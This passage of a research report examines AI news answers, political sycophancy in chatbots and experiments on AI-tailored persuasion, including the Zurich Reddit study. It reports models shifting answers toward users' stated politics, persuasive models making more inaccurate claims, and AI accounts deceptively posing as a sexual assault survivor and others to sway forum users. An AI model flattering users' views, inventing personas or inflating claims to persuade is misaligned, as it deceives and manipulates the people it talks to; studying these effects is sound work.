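In a large experiment at the *Washington Post*, AI answers gave readers more material on the topics that many other readers followed, and more on other topics too. We might have expected the answers to leave people with even less in common than a personalised page does, because someone who asks an AI system about the news may never open an article, and nobody else may ever read the reply written for them.

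### How the *Washington Post* built its answers

In November 2024, the *Washington Post* launched Ask The Post AI, which answers readers' questions. The software searches the paper's archive for relevant articles, and a language model then writes a short summary with links to them. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, gives the model real reporting to work from, although the *Post* still asked readers to check the answers against the articles.

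According to the newspaper's launch announcement, quoted in Price's *Experimental Research Tools* (2024), the tool uses articles published since 2016 and ranks them by relevance to the question. If no article scores highly enough, the reader gets no answer. Langsner's *The Washington Post*, a product manager's account of the project, describes the hard part as getting the model to decline to answer when the paper hasn't covered a subject well enough.

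Suppose the newspaper in the swimming-pool town had such a tool, and a resident asked it what the pool costs. If the search found both the original report and the bookkeeper's letter, the answer could explain that the £400,000 includes a roof repair. If it found only the report, everyone who asked would probably get the misleading figure.

The *Post* tested its tool before the launch. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed the records of 37,561 readers who searched the site between 1 October and 7 November 2024. Ordinary search results were all that 26,639 readers saw. The other 10,922 also saw an AI answer above the results, with links to up to five source articles.

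### More of the popular topics, and more of the others

The researchers used software to sort the archive into 58 topics, and an article could belong to several. One that was 60% about politics and 40% about economics added 0.6 to a reader's politics total and 0.4 to their economics total. An AI answer counted as much as an article, and its topic shares were averaged from the articles it cited.

They then ranked the topics by how many people in the ordinary-search group had opened an article mainly about each one. The top 14 included Israel and Palestine, abortion, immigration and national politics, but also cooking and the Catholic Church. Lee and colleagues call material on these 14 topics "shared information". The table lists them as widely read topics, because people can read about the same topic without learning the same facts.

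| Measure | Ordinary search | With AI answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Articles and answers per reader on widely read topics | 0.68 | 1.14 |
| Articles and answers per reader on other topics | 0.69 | 1.34 |
| Readers who received something mainly about a widely read topic | 36.9% | 55.4% |
| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Average share of a reader's consumption on the ten most popular topics | 40.7% | 36.7% |

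The effective number of topics is 4 for someone who divides their reading equally among four topics, and lower if one of the four dominates. The last two rows cover only people who received at least two articles or answers.

Total consumption at the *Post* grew by 82%. Consumption of the widely read topics rose by 69%, while consumption of the others almost doubled, so the widely read topics fell from about 50% to 46% of the total. People therefore received more about common topics and also more variety. At *Aftenposten*, by contrast, personalisation had spread almost the same number of clicks over more articles each day.

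### Does a displayed answer count as reading?

These gains come almost entirely from the answers themselves, which accounted for 98% of the increase in consumption of the widely read topics. Through opened articles alone, those topics reached 36.9% of readers with ordinary search and 35.1% of those with AI answers.

The researchers counted an answer as consumed if it appeared on the screen. Their totals imply that answers averaged around 100 words and articles around 1,200, so counting them equally gives answers too much weight. The number of words in the articles and answers that readers received rose by only 14%. If each answer counts as half an article, the 69% increase falls to about 35%. If it counts as a tenth, the increase is about 8%.

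People probably did read many of the answers, since they averaged 74 seconds per search, compared with 60 in the other group. A short answer can also be worth more than its length suggests, because someone who reads 100 words to the end may learn more than someone who gives up on a long article after two paragraphs. The direction of the result therefore seems sound, but its size depends heavily on how much an answer is worth.

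Lee and colleagues also compared every possible pair of readers within each group. On a scale where 1 means that two people divided their reading among topics in the same proportions, average similarity was 0.026 with ordinary search and 0.068 with AI answers. Any pair that included someone with no recorded reading scored zero, which strongly affects this comparison. About 60% of people with ordinary search opened an article that the researchers could classify, while about 89% of those with AI answers opened one or received a classifiable answer. Both members of a random pair therefore had recorded reading a little over a third of the time with ordinary search and about four-fifths of the time with AI answers.

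Most of the rise in similarity came from this difference. AI answers gave something to read to people who would otherwise have searched and read nothing. It is unclear whether they also made active readers more alike, because the result depended on how articles were assigned to topics. When both people in a pair had read something, they were more alike with AI answers if an article could belong to several topics, but less alike if each article had only one.

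The topics are also very broad, so a question about the pool's costs and one about a new car park might both fall under local affairs. Lee and colleagues point out that overlapping topics don't show that people met the same facts or viewpoints. Unlike people who use different chatbots, everyone in the experiment was also searching the same newspaper's archive, so the answers could draw only on reporting that had passed through one newsroom.

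The experiment was running during the American presidential election on 5 November, when many people wanted the same news. The increase remained when the researchers left out ten political topics, including immigration, abortion and Israel and Palestine. Election coverage is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, although people may search differently in a quieter month.

The *Post* assigned readers to the groups itself and didn't disclose the code it used. The share who received AI answers varied from day to day, so the researchers compared people who had first searched on the same day. The groups also differed slightly in what they had done on the site beforehand, but adjusting for this hardly changed the results.

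### Did the answers depend on the reader?

None of the descriptions of Ask The Post AI mentions using a reader's history, location or interests. The answers almost certainly depended only on the question, so two people who typed the same words would have received summaries of much the same articles. The experiment therefore compared two ways of searching a common archive and didn't test personalised answers.

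Even without a profile, people can receive different answers because they ask different questions, and their wording can reveal their opinions. A resident who asks "Is the council exaggerating the pool's costs?" may get the bookkeeper's letter, while one who asks "How much would closing the pool save?" may get the council's statement.

The *Post* has since used listeners' histories to choose stories for its AI podcast, and Chappell reported that it planned to let listeners ask follow-up questions. Such a service could combine a personal selection of stories with private answers, and the 2024 experiment can't show what effect that would have.

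### Answers that reflect the user's politics

General-purpose chatbots often have more information about the person asking. ChatGPT can save details from earlier conversations in its memory, and users can write custom instructions that apply to every new one. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) tested whether this information affected ChatGPT's answers. They invented two American users with opposite views on abortion, gun rights, vaccination and diversity programmes, and told ChatGPT each user's views through its memory or custom instructions, without naming a party. They then asked eight questions about other subjects and compared the answers with those from an account without this information.

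When ChatGPT was asked for three news stories from March 2025, its choice of events showed no connection to the user's politics. The stories varied from one day to the next even for the same user. Answers about the effects of climate change were also much the same for everyone. Answers differed most clearly on questions about what people should do. With the Republican views in its instructions, ChatGPT suggested improving America by finishing the border barriers. With the Democratic views, it suggested investing in clean energy. Both answers recommended better education, but one emphasised local school choice and the other funding gaps between racial and income groups.

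Most questions were asked only once in each setting, so it is hard to tell how much of this came from politics and how much from chance. On a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1, the Republican and Democratic answers based on memory scored an average of 0.24. The two sets of Republican answers, one based on memory and one on instructions, scored 0.23, so their wording was no more alike than that of the Republican and Democratic answers. The two sets of Democratic answers were somewhat more alike, at 0.30, but each was just as close to the answers from the account with no information.

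*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) provides much stronger evidence, from 7,500 conversations with systems from six developers. Simulated users revealed a randomly assigned political view in small talk, asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT-5.5 moved towards the views of every kind of user, while Google's Gemma 4 declined to take a position with anyone. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never with anyone else. Grok 4.3 moved towards conservatives' views but gave liberals centrist answers.

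Five of the six systems kept the same position on climate change and Nazism for every user. Grok accommodated climate sceptics the most. These results suggest that people with opposing politics will usually get similar answers where the evidence or moral consensus is strong, but may get different ones where the public is divided. Two neighbours might get the same explanation of why the climate is warming but opposite advice about what the government should do.

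Briefly telling a model which party one supports can also change its answers substantially. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans strongly disagree. With no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70–77% of the questions. This fell to 14–43% when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat. The questions were multiple-choice, so the models had to pick a side. In an ordinary conversation, a model can explain both positions, which would give the two users more arguments in common.

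### When does a model agree with the user?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user. It arises partly because developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers they agree with. A sycophantic model will give opposing answers to users with opposing views, even if nobody designed it to divide them.

More information about the user doesn't always make this worse. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026), nine models answered the same prompts with and without a short description of an invented user's traits, such as age, education and personality. Another model then compared each pair of answers. A score of 50% means the description made no difference.

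In debates, the personalised answer was more open to the user's opinion 70.4% of the time. In personal advice, it was more accepting of the user's framing of the problem only 26.8% of the time, so the models usually challenged users more when given a description of them. The models also offered more emotional support. When users asked who was to blame in a quarrel, personalisation made almost no difference to how the models assigned responsibility.

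A model can therefore become warmer without agreeing more. The debate result is the most worrying for shared information because political conversations often resemble debates, but a more open answer isn't necessarily a change of position. In a separate test with one model and ten rounds of argument, a description of the opponent didn't by itself significantly increase how often the model abandoned its position. The model abandoned its position more often when the opponent's arguments drew on personal experience. All the users in these experiments were simulated, and real people may reveal less about themselves or argue less persistently.

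### If people choose models that share their politics

People could get different answers by choosing different chatbots, even if each chatbot gave all its users the same answers. In an experiment in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), people chose between two AI fact-checkers with opposite political leanings. Most liberals (88.8%) and moderates (75.4%) chose the left-leaning one, while most conservatives (64.2%) chose the right-leaning one.

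*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) examines what could happen if Democrats mostly use one model and Republicans another, and each developer trains its model on its own users' feedback. The models may become more different, which could then make their audiences even more one-sided.

To test the effect of feedback, the researchers made two copies of each model. They trained one on simulated feedback from an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other on simulated feedback from an audience that was 90% Republican. They then gave both copies 160 new survey questions that divide the parties. The two copies of Mistral-7B chose different answers on 12.1% of the questions, compared with 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 40.9% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. In every run, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave answers that were,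 on average, more popular with Democrats.

The training was deliberately extreme. With weaker training, the copies differed on only 3.1% of the questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral. Real audiences also seem much less divided. In a companion experiment, Republicans were more likely to choose Grok and Democrats to choose Claude, but the largest reported gap between the parties was about 20 percentage points. With two models and parties of equal size, that gap would split each model's audience about 60 to 40.

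Developers could also prevent much of the divergence by training on feedback from everyone. In a smaller test with one model family, copies trained on separate feedback differed on 31.9% of questions, compared with 3.8% when both learned from the whole population. However, a developer can't easily get feedback from users of a competitor's model. The researchers' simulation of 5,000 users and four models produced a self-reinforcing split only when users cared enough about whether a model matched their politics and the models learned strongly enough from their own users. Nobody has yet shown that commercial models are splitting this way.

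### How many people get news from chatbots?

So far, most people who get news from chatbots use them to supplement other sources. The Reuters Institute found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, but only 1% of people called them their main source. Weekly use was 17% among the youngest adults and 5% among the oldest. These figures cover stand-alone chatbots, not AI summaries in search engines.

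Chatbots are most popular with people who already follow the news closely. Among the most intensive news consumers, 18% used them, compared with 7% of people who got news once a day. Use was also above average among people on the far left (16%) and far right (15%), who may be especially likely to get one-sided answers if a model's answers reflect their views. But these groups tend to be interested in news, so many of them probably see the main stories elsewhere too.

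People who click through from an answer to the original article can still read the same text as everyone else. In 27 countries and territories, 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. The chatbot figure is low mainly because only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news. Among those users, roughly four in ten said they always or often clicked through, although people may exaggerate how often they check. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, 44% of chatbot users who click through do so to verify facts and 43% to check the source.

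The *Post* experiment recorded readers' behaviour rather than asking them about it. In the AI group, readers next opened an article cited in the answer after 14% of searches, and an ordinary search result after another 32%. In the other group, 53% of searches led directly to an article. The answers therefore replaced some visits to articles, but nearly half of the AI group's searches still led to one.

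### Why a few models could make information more uniform

If a town's residents are evenly divided among ten newspapers, two people picked at random have a 10% chance of reading the same one. If they are evenly divided among three chatbots, the chance of using the same one is 33%. If a chatbot gave everybody the same facts, people who had stopped reading the same newspapers could again have information in common, but they would also all be exposed to its mistakes and omissions.

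Different models may also give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared responses from 25 models to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Software that compares the meaning of texts rated different models' responses as 71–82% similar on average. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that these percentages mean little without a proper comparison, because any two answers to the same prompt will have something in common. For example, people asked for a metaphor about time might all mention rivers too.

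*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) adds a comparison with people. Answers from different models were 75% similar on average, compared with about 66% for answers from different people, and most pairs of models were above that human average. Models therefore seem to be more uniform than people, but by less than the original figures might suggest. The prompts were also open-ended, and two models that choose the same metaphor could still give different figures for the cost of a swimming pool.

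For news, a system's choice of sources may matter more than its style. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) examined a public AI service in Iceland that could search the web. Across 287 answers, the service cited nine Icelandic news outlets but never RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. Readers of any political leaning who relied on those answers would have missed any information that only RÚV had reported.

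AI answers can make what people read more uniform in some ways and more divergent in others. People may learn about the same events from a few models that draw on similar sources, while sycophantic answers give them different reasons and recommendations. They would then know about the same topics but share fewer arguments about them.

Even identical answers wouldn't create common knowledge by themselves, because people receive them in private. The parent who doesn't want to sit alone in the public gallery at Thursday's meeting couldn't tell how many neighbours had asked the same chatbot about it.

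## How does AI tailor persuasion to one person, and how much does the tailoring add?

A chatbot that agrees with its user may influence opinions without anyone intending it. Someone campaigning to save the swimming pool could influence them deliberately by telling the same model to change people's minds and giving it information about each person. In most experiments so far, that information has added little to the AI's persuasiveness.

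An AI's total persuasive effect is different from the amount that tailoring adds. Suppose support for keeping the pool averages 50 out of 100 among residents who haven't discussed it, 58 among those who talked to an AI that had no information about them, and 59 among those who talked to the same AI after it received a profile of them. The tailored AI raised support by nine points, but only one of those points comes from tailoring. Someone who compared only the first and last groups could easily credit all nine points to tailoring.

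### Microtargeting

Before generative AI, campaigners varied their messages mainly through microtargeting, which means using personal data to pick out narrow groups and sending each group its own prepared message. The pool campaigner might send households with young children a leaflet about swimming lessons, and everyone else a leaflet about the council's misleading £400,000 figure. The technique became notorious after press reports that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used it in Britain's 2016 referendum on the European Union and that year's American presidential election.

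Microtargeting works better than a single good message only if different groups respond best to different messages. The table gives invented figures for two towns where half the households are families.

| Rise in support for the pool, in points | Lessons leaflet | Cost leaflet |
|---|---:|---:|
| Town A, families | 6 | 2 |
| Town A, other households | 2 | 6 |
| Town B, families | 6 | 5 |
| Town B, other households | 5 | 4 |

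In Town A, sending everyone the same leaflet raises support by an average of four points, and matching the leaflets to the groups raises it by six. If the campaigner's data are wrong and the leaflets go to the wrong groups, support rises by only two. In Town B, the lessons leaflet works better for everyone, so the campaigner gains nothing from knowing who has children. Much of the disagreement about tailored persuasion is over whether real audiences are more like Town A or Town B.

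Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* that microtargeting was also limited because profiling people and writing for each group took work, and because there was no dialogue. A language model can write a new message for every household and answer objections.

### What an AI can tailor to

The simplest method is to add a few demographic facts to the model's instructions, such as "38-year-old woman, two children, votes Labour". The model must then predict which arguments will appeal to such a person. These predictions can be wrong, as when it emphasises swimming lessons to a mother whose children already swim well.

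An AI has to guess less about people who have stated their beliefs. For example, if a resident has written that the local pool is a waste of money because hardly anyone uses it, the AI can start with attendance figures.

Every chatbot also adapts to what someone says during the conversation, even without a profile of them. An "untailored" chatbot in an experiment therefore still responds to the individual, so comparing it with a tailored one only measures how much prior information about the person adds to persuasion.

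With long-term memory, an AI can learn from earlier attempts to persuade the same person. *MERIT* (2026) describes a system with four kinds of memory for each person: what they discussed before, how trusting and receptive they currently are, which tactics have worked on them, and how they make concessions. A personal agent could have even more information, since agents can draw on data from other apps as well as past conversations (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, *Tailored to you*, 2026). With access to the resident's calendar, for example, an agent might know that their daughter swims on Tuesdays.

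### The largest experiment

The best measurements come from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025). In three studies, 76,977 British adults talked about political issues with one of 19 models, which argued for 707 positions in all. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

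The researchers tried three ways of using personal information. In the first, they gave the model the person's initial rating and written explanation of it. In the second, they trained models on past conversations, along with this information and nine demographic and political facts about each participant, such as age, gender and party. In the third, they gave all this information to a second model that chose between possible replies.

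On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. With so many participants, the researchers could be fairly sure the true figure was between 0.22 and 0.64. No method of personalisation added more than one point in any of the studies. The table compares personalisation with other ways of making an AI more persuasive.

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
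|---|---:|
| Giving the AI information about the person | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the AI to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies (commercial models) | 0.63 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

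The last three rows are about post-training, the further training of a finished model towards a goal. The researchers trained a "reward model" on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the AI wrote at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. With this method, a small open model that can run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the most successful conversations made no significant difference.

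The reward model took account of everything the person had said so far, so it was partly adapting the conversation to the individual. The 0.43 points therefore measure only the value of a profile, not the value of responding to what someone says. The experiment gives only a rough idea of how much responding adds. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions by 2.9 points more than a 200-word message written by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points. But the conversations also took longer and contained more arguments, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the AI's responses to what people said.

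The researchers compared several prompting strategies with a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Asking the AI for facts and evidence worked best, making it 27% more persuasive. Two methods that seem more personal did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which a campaigner draws out and listens to people's experiences.

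Part of the effect lasted. A month later, people who had talked with GPT-4o still showed between 36% and 42% of the original change.

### More facts, and more of them wrong

The number of factual claims an AI made was the best predictor of how persuasive it was. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more opinion change. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions.

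Hackenburg and his co-authors had another model check 466,769 claims against the web, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But instructing the models to use information reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in one of the studies. The newer GPT-4o was much more persuasive than the older one, but also about 13 percentage points less accurate.

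The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive settings would change opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across the settings they tested. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one on average.

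The inaccurate claims don't seem to be what made the AI persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracies probably arise because a model producing as many facts as possible starts to include doubtful ones. For example, an AI arguing for the pool might first mention the roof repair and later cite an attendance figure that nobody recorded.

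### What the 81.2% compares

The figure most often quoted as evidence for tailoring comes from an experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which 900 Americans took part in short online debates with either GPT-4 or another person. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. The researchers measured whether participants moved towards their opponent's side, and compared each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal information.

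| Opponent | Odds of greater agreement, compared with a human without personal information |
|---|---:|
| GPT-4 with personal information | 81.2% higher |
| GPT-4 without personal information | 21.9% higher (not significant) |
| Human with personal information | 15.7% lower (not significant) |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The 81.2% therefore combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the personal information. To isolate the effect of tailoring, we have to compare the two versions of GPT-4:

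**1.812 ÷ 1.219 = 1.487, or odds 48.7% higher with personal information**

Even this smaller figure is very uncertain, because only 150 people debated each version. The original article reported the difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04) because of a calculation error. In *Author Correction*, published in September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected the value to P = 0.07, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 2.9% reduction in the odds to a 127.6% increase. They now write that this comparison can't conclusively establish that personalisation gave GPT-4 an additional advantage.

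Other researchers have repeated the larger figure without separating the two effects. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, credit the 81.2% to personalisation and at one point describe it as an increase in the probability of persuasion, although it is an increase in the odds. They also used it to set their sample size. In their experiment, 835 Americans read either a neutral text or AI-written texts on ten political issues. GPT-4's texts changed opinions no more than the neutral text did, but all the AI texts were tailored, so the experiment couldn't measure what tailoring added.

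Hackenburg and colleagues precisely estimated a small effect from tailoring. Salvi and colleagues found a possibly larger effect, but their estimate is very imprecise, so the two results conflict less than they first appear to. Salvi and colleagues also limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. An AI can't win by piling up facts in so little space, so choosing the right argument for the person may matter more.

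### Short appeals for money

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) later tested tailoring in posts of up to 280 characters. In two experiments, they showed Americans posts asking for donations to six cancer charities. Participants could keep a ten-cent bonus or give any part of it to the charities. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a very different kind of person.

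In the first experiment, the tailored posts raised no more than the generic ones, while the wrongly tailored posts raised less. In the second, readers gave an average of 13.7% of their bonus after reading a tailored post and 11.1% after reading a generic one. The difference was statistically significant but amounts to about a quarter of a cent.

The gain in the second experiment also covers posts by both AI and people. GPT-4.5's posts were the same as before, but the researchers recruited new human writers and asked them to appeal to people like themselves. The new writers may have produced some of the gain, although the researchers found no significant difference between AI and human writers in how much tailoring helped.

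In both experiments, readers rated GPT-4.5's tailored posts no more persuasive than its generic ones, and its wrongly tailored posts less persuasive. If those ratings reflect actual persuasion, a charity that used GPT-4.5 to tailor its posts would make them less persuasive when its data were wrong, with no gain from accurate data to make up for it.

### When people notice the tailoring

Tailoring can also make an AI less persuasive when the information is correct. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in Britain to set a flood-protection budget for an invented city. Participants read the experts' recommendation, then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4 that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks. Some assistants explained the arguments through the participant's work, studies or hobbies, and some used a warm style with greetings, praise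 and emojis.

The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Adding either the personal explanations or the warm style alone reduced its effect on people's confidence in the experts by about seven points out of 100, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Yazan and colleagues suggest that references to a person's background may seem natural from a friendly assistant but odd from a neutral one.

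The assistants made their tailoring obvious, with phrases such as "Let me explain it based on your background in…", whereas a campaigner would probably be subtler. The personal explanations were also longer and easier to read. When the researchers adjusted for these differences, the separate effects of tailoring and warmth were no longer significant. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that this kind of tailoring doesn't help than that it does harm.

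It also shows that an AI can change many people's minds without a profile of them. Between 54% and 60% of the people who had at first approved the experts' budget rejected it after talking to an assistant, and the four versions of the assistant didn't differ significantly.

Results for online arguments are just as mixed. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) had a model reply to toxic Reddit posts and tested 36 ways of producing the replies. Readers found the replies more persuasive when the model had simply received the preceding conversation and some of the user's earlier posts. Several other methods made the replies worse. The readers were paid judges, and the people who wrote the toxic posts might have reacted differently. Cima and colleagues cite a field experiment by Bär and colleagues in which replies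 that responded to the content of hateful posts increased toxicity, while generic warnings reduced hateful posting.

### Five days of conversations

Most of these experiments lasted only a few minutes, but a personal assistant may talk to someone for years. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind followed 992 people who asked an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. For one group, the AI received summaries of their earlier conversations. For another, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and for a third, it received no personal information.

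After the first day, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the AI's advice than those in the third group. The AI had already been told to personalise, which may have changed how it wrote. Memory can't explain the difference, because on the first day there were no earlier conversations to remember. Over the five days, all three groups became more willing to follow the AI's advice and felt closer to it. The questionnaire group's willingness caught up somewhat, and personalisation made no difference to how close people felt.

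Memory did seem to affect how much people revealed: everyone disclosed more personal details as the days passed, but the number rose faster in the group whose AI had memory. Such an AI could therefore build an increasingly detailed profile from what people volunteer. In a task after the last conversation, the group whose AI had memory also accepted more of the AI's plausible suggestions than the third group did, but not more of its impossible ones. Both findings come from exploratory analyses, in which chance results are more likely. The study measured willingness to take advice, and nobody had told the AI to change people's political opinions.

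A much smaller experiment suggests that an AI could use information people don't know they are giving. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear virtual-reality headsets while GPT-4 Turbo argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the model received their heart rate and pupil size. People moved towards the model's position in 25 of 47 conversations with this data and in 12 of 46 without it.

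The difference is large, but the model also received extra instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. In those conversations it asked fewer questions and made more statements, which could have been more persuasive whatever the person's heart rate. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the model the same instructions with someone else's heart rate.

### Why the results conflict

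Findings conflict partly because researchers made different comparisons. According to Yazan and colleagues, Lin and colleagues identified personalisation as the most effective strategy when they analysed three political experiments in which every chatbot was personalised. In a fourth experiment, they added a group that received untailored answers and found no significant difference. Other well-known experiments, including one in which Costello and colleagues used AI to weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories, also tailored every persuasive conversation, so they can show that AI persuades but can't show that tailoring is the reason.

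The profiles were also fairly crude, since six demographic facts are a poor guide to which argument for a swimming pool will appeal to someone. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts the small effects that Hackenburg and colleagues found with a 2024 study in which AI messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. Teeny and Matz, whom Yazan and colleagues cite, argue that tailoring to a trait won't help if the person doesn't care about it, and that personality and moral values are a better basis. This is a reasonable objection to demographic tests, but a weaker one to Hackenburg and colleagues' method of giving the AI each person's own explanation of their opinion, which is what a campaigner would most like to know.

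A strong general argument leaves less for tailoring to add. If most people who want to close the pool haven't heard about the roof repair, telling all of them about it may work better than finding a different argument for each. Hackenburg and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since instructing the AI to provide facts added about five times as much to its persuasiveness as giving it a profile.

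Finally, Salvi and colleagues used GPT-4 and Cima and colleagues used Llama 2, both several generations old. A newer model may make better use of the same profile, but it may also make better arguments without one, so we can't assume that tailoring will become more important as models improve. None of these experiments gave an AI years of someone's messages, purchases and appointments and told it to change that person's political opinions. If tailoring can have a large effect, researchers would be most likely to find it by testing a personal agent with that much data.

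### What newer models can do without a profile

AI persuasion has since become considerably stronger. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. Six months later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, reported a clear advantage for AI. They tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They changed opinions by 8.3 points on average, and the AI changed them by 4.6 points more.

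The AI relied on the same strategy with everyone, which was to provide information. Its main advantage seems to have been speed. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The unrestricted AI was also more persuasive than human persuaders in nearly all of the demographic, political and psychological groups the researchers examined. This looks more like Town B than Town A, although the experiment didn't test whether different arguments would have suited different groups.

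Facts may not be the best approach for every model, though. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI conversations with campaign videos about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Conversations raised support by 20 percentage points on average and a video by 13.5. Telling the models to use information made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to 13.

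Facts also seem to matter less when the aim is to make people act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a short conversation with an AI increased the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Of eight strategies, providing information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures.

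We therefore can't assume that tailoring adds as little to action as it does to opinion change. The AI's effect on signatures was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so a campaigner with good personal data could also use it to choose whom to contact, without tailoring the message to each person.

### Use outside the laboratory

Nearly all of these participants were paid, and most people have no reason to spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about politics. A secret experiment that became public in 2025 avoided this problem by studying people who were already arguing online. Over several months, researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to change it. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. The AI accounts used invented identities, including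 a sexual assault survivor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

Some of the comments were tailored to individual users. One model guessed the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, and another used the guesses to write a reply. Users on the forum can give a comment a "delta" if it changes their view. In a draft summary, the researchers reported that tailored comments earned a delta 18% of the time and untailored ones 17%, compared with about 3% for comments by ordinary users. Once again, the AI appeared far more persuasive than people, and the profile added almost nothing. The comparison with ordinary users is less reliable, because they chose which posts to answer and presumably didn't invent a personal history to support each argument. After protests from the forum's moderators and users, the researchers decided not to publish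 the full results.

Covert influence operations can benefit from AI without tailoring anything. An operator can produce propaganda more cheaply by using a model to write hundreds of articles or social media comments, but everyone who comes across a particular article reads the same text. Individual tailoring would require the operator to use what they knew about a particular reader, as the Zurich researchers did.

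In June 2026, five months before the American midterm elections, Hackenburg, Wagner and their co-authors wrote that political campaigns and covert influence operations were reportedly using AI to exchange text messages with voters and other members of the public. Campaigns already sent billions of text messages in each election cycle, and volunteers used special platforms to hold conversations with voters. An AI that replaces these volunteers can adapt to each voter's replies, which is a kind of tailoring, but it could do this knowing only the voter's phone number. The fact that it replies therefore doesn't show whether the campaign has given it a profile of the voter.

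It also doesn't show whether anyone changed their vote. A campaign could measure how much its data add to the AI's persuasiveness by giving the AI profiles of a randomly chosen half of the voters, having it talk to the other half without profiles, and comparing the results.

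## Where does the comparison with newspapers hold, and where does it fail?

People who use personalised news as a guide to AI persuasion can draw opposite conclusions from it. A reassuring argument goes like this:

1. Newspapers personalised their pages, and this did little measurable harm to what people have in common.
2. AI persuasion is another kind of personalisation.
3. AI persuasion will therefore do little harm.

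An alarmed argument starts from a different view of the same history:

1. Personalisation divided the public.
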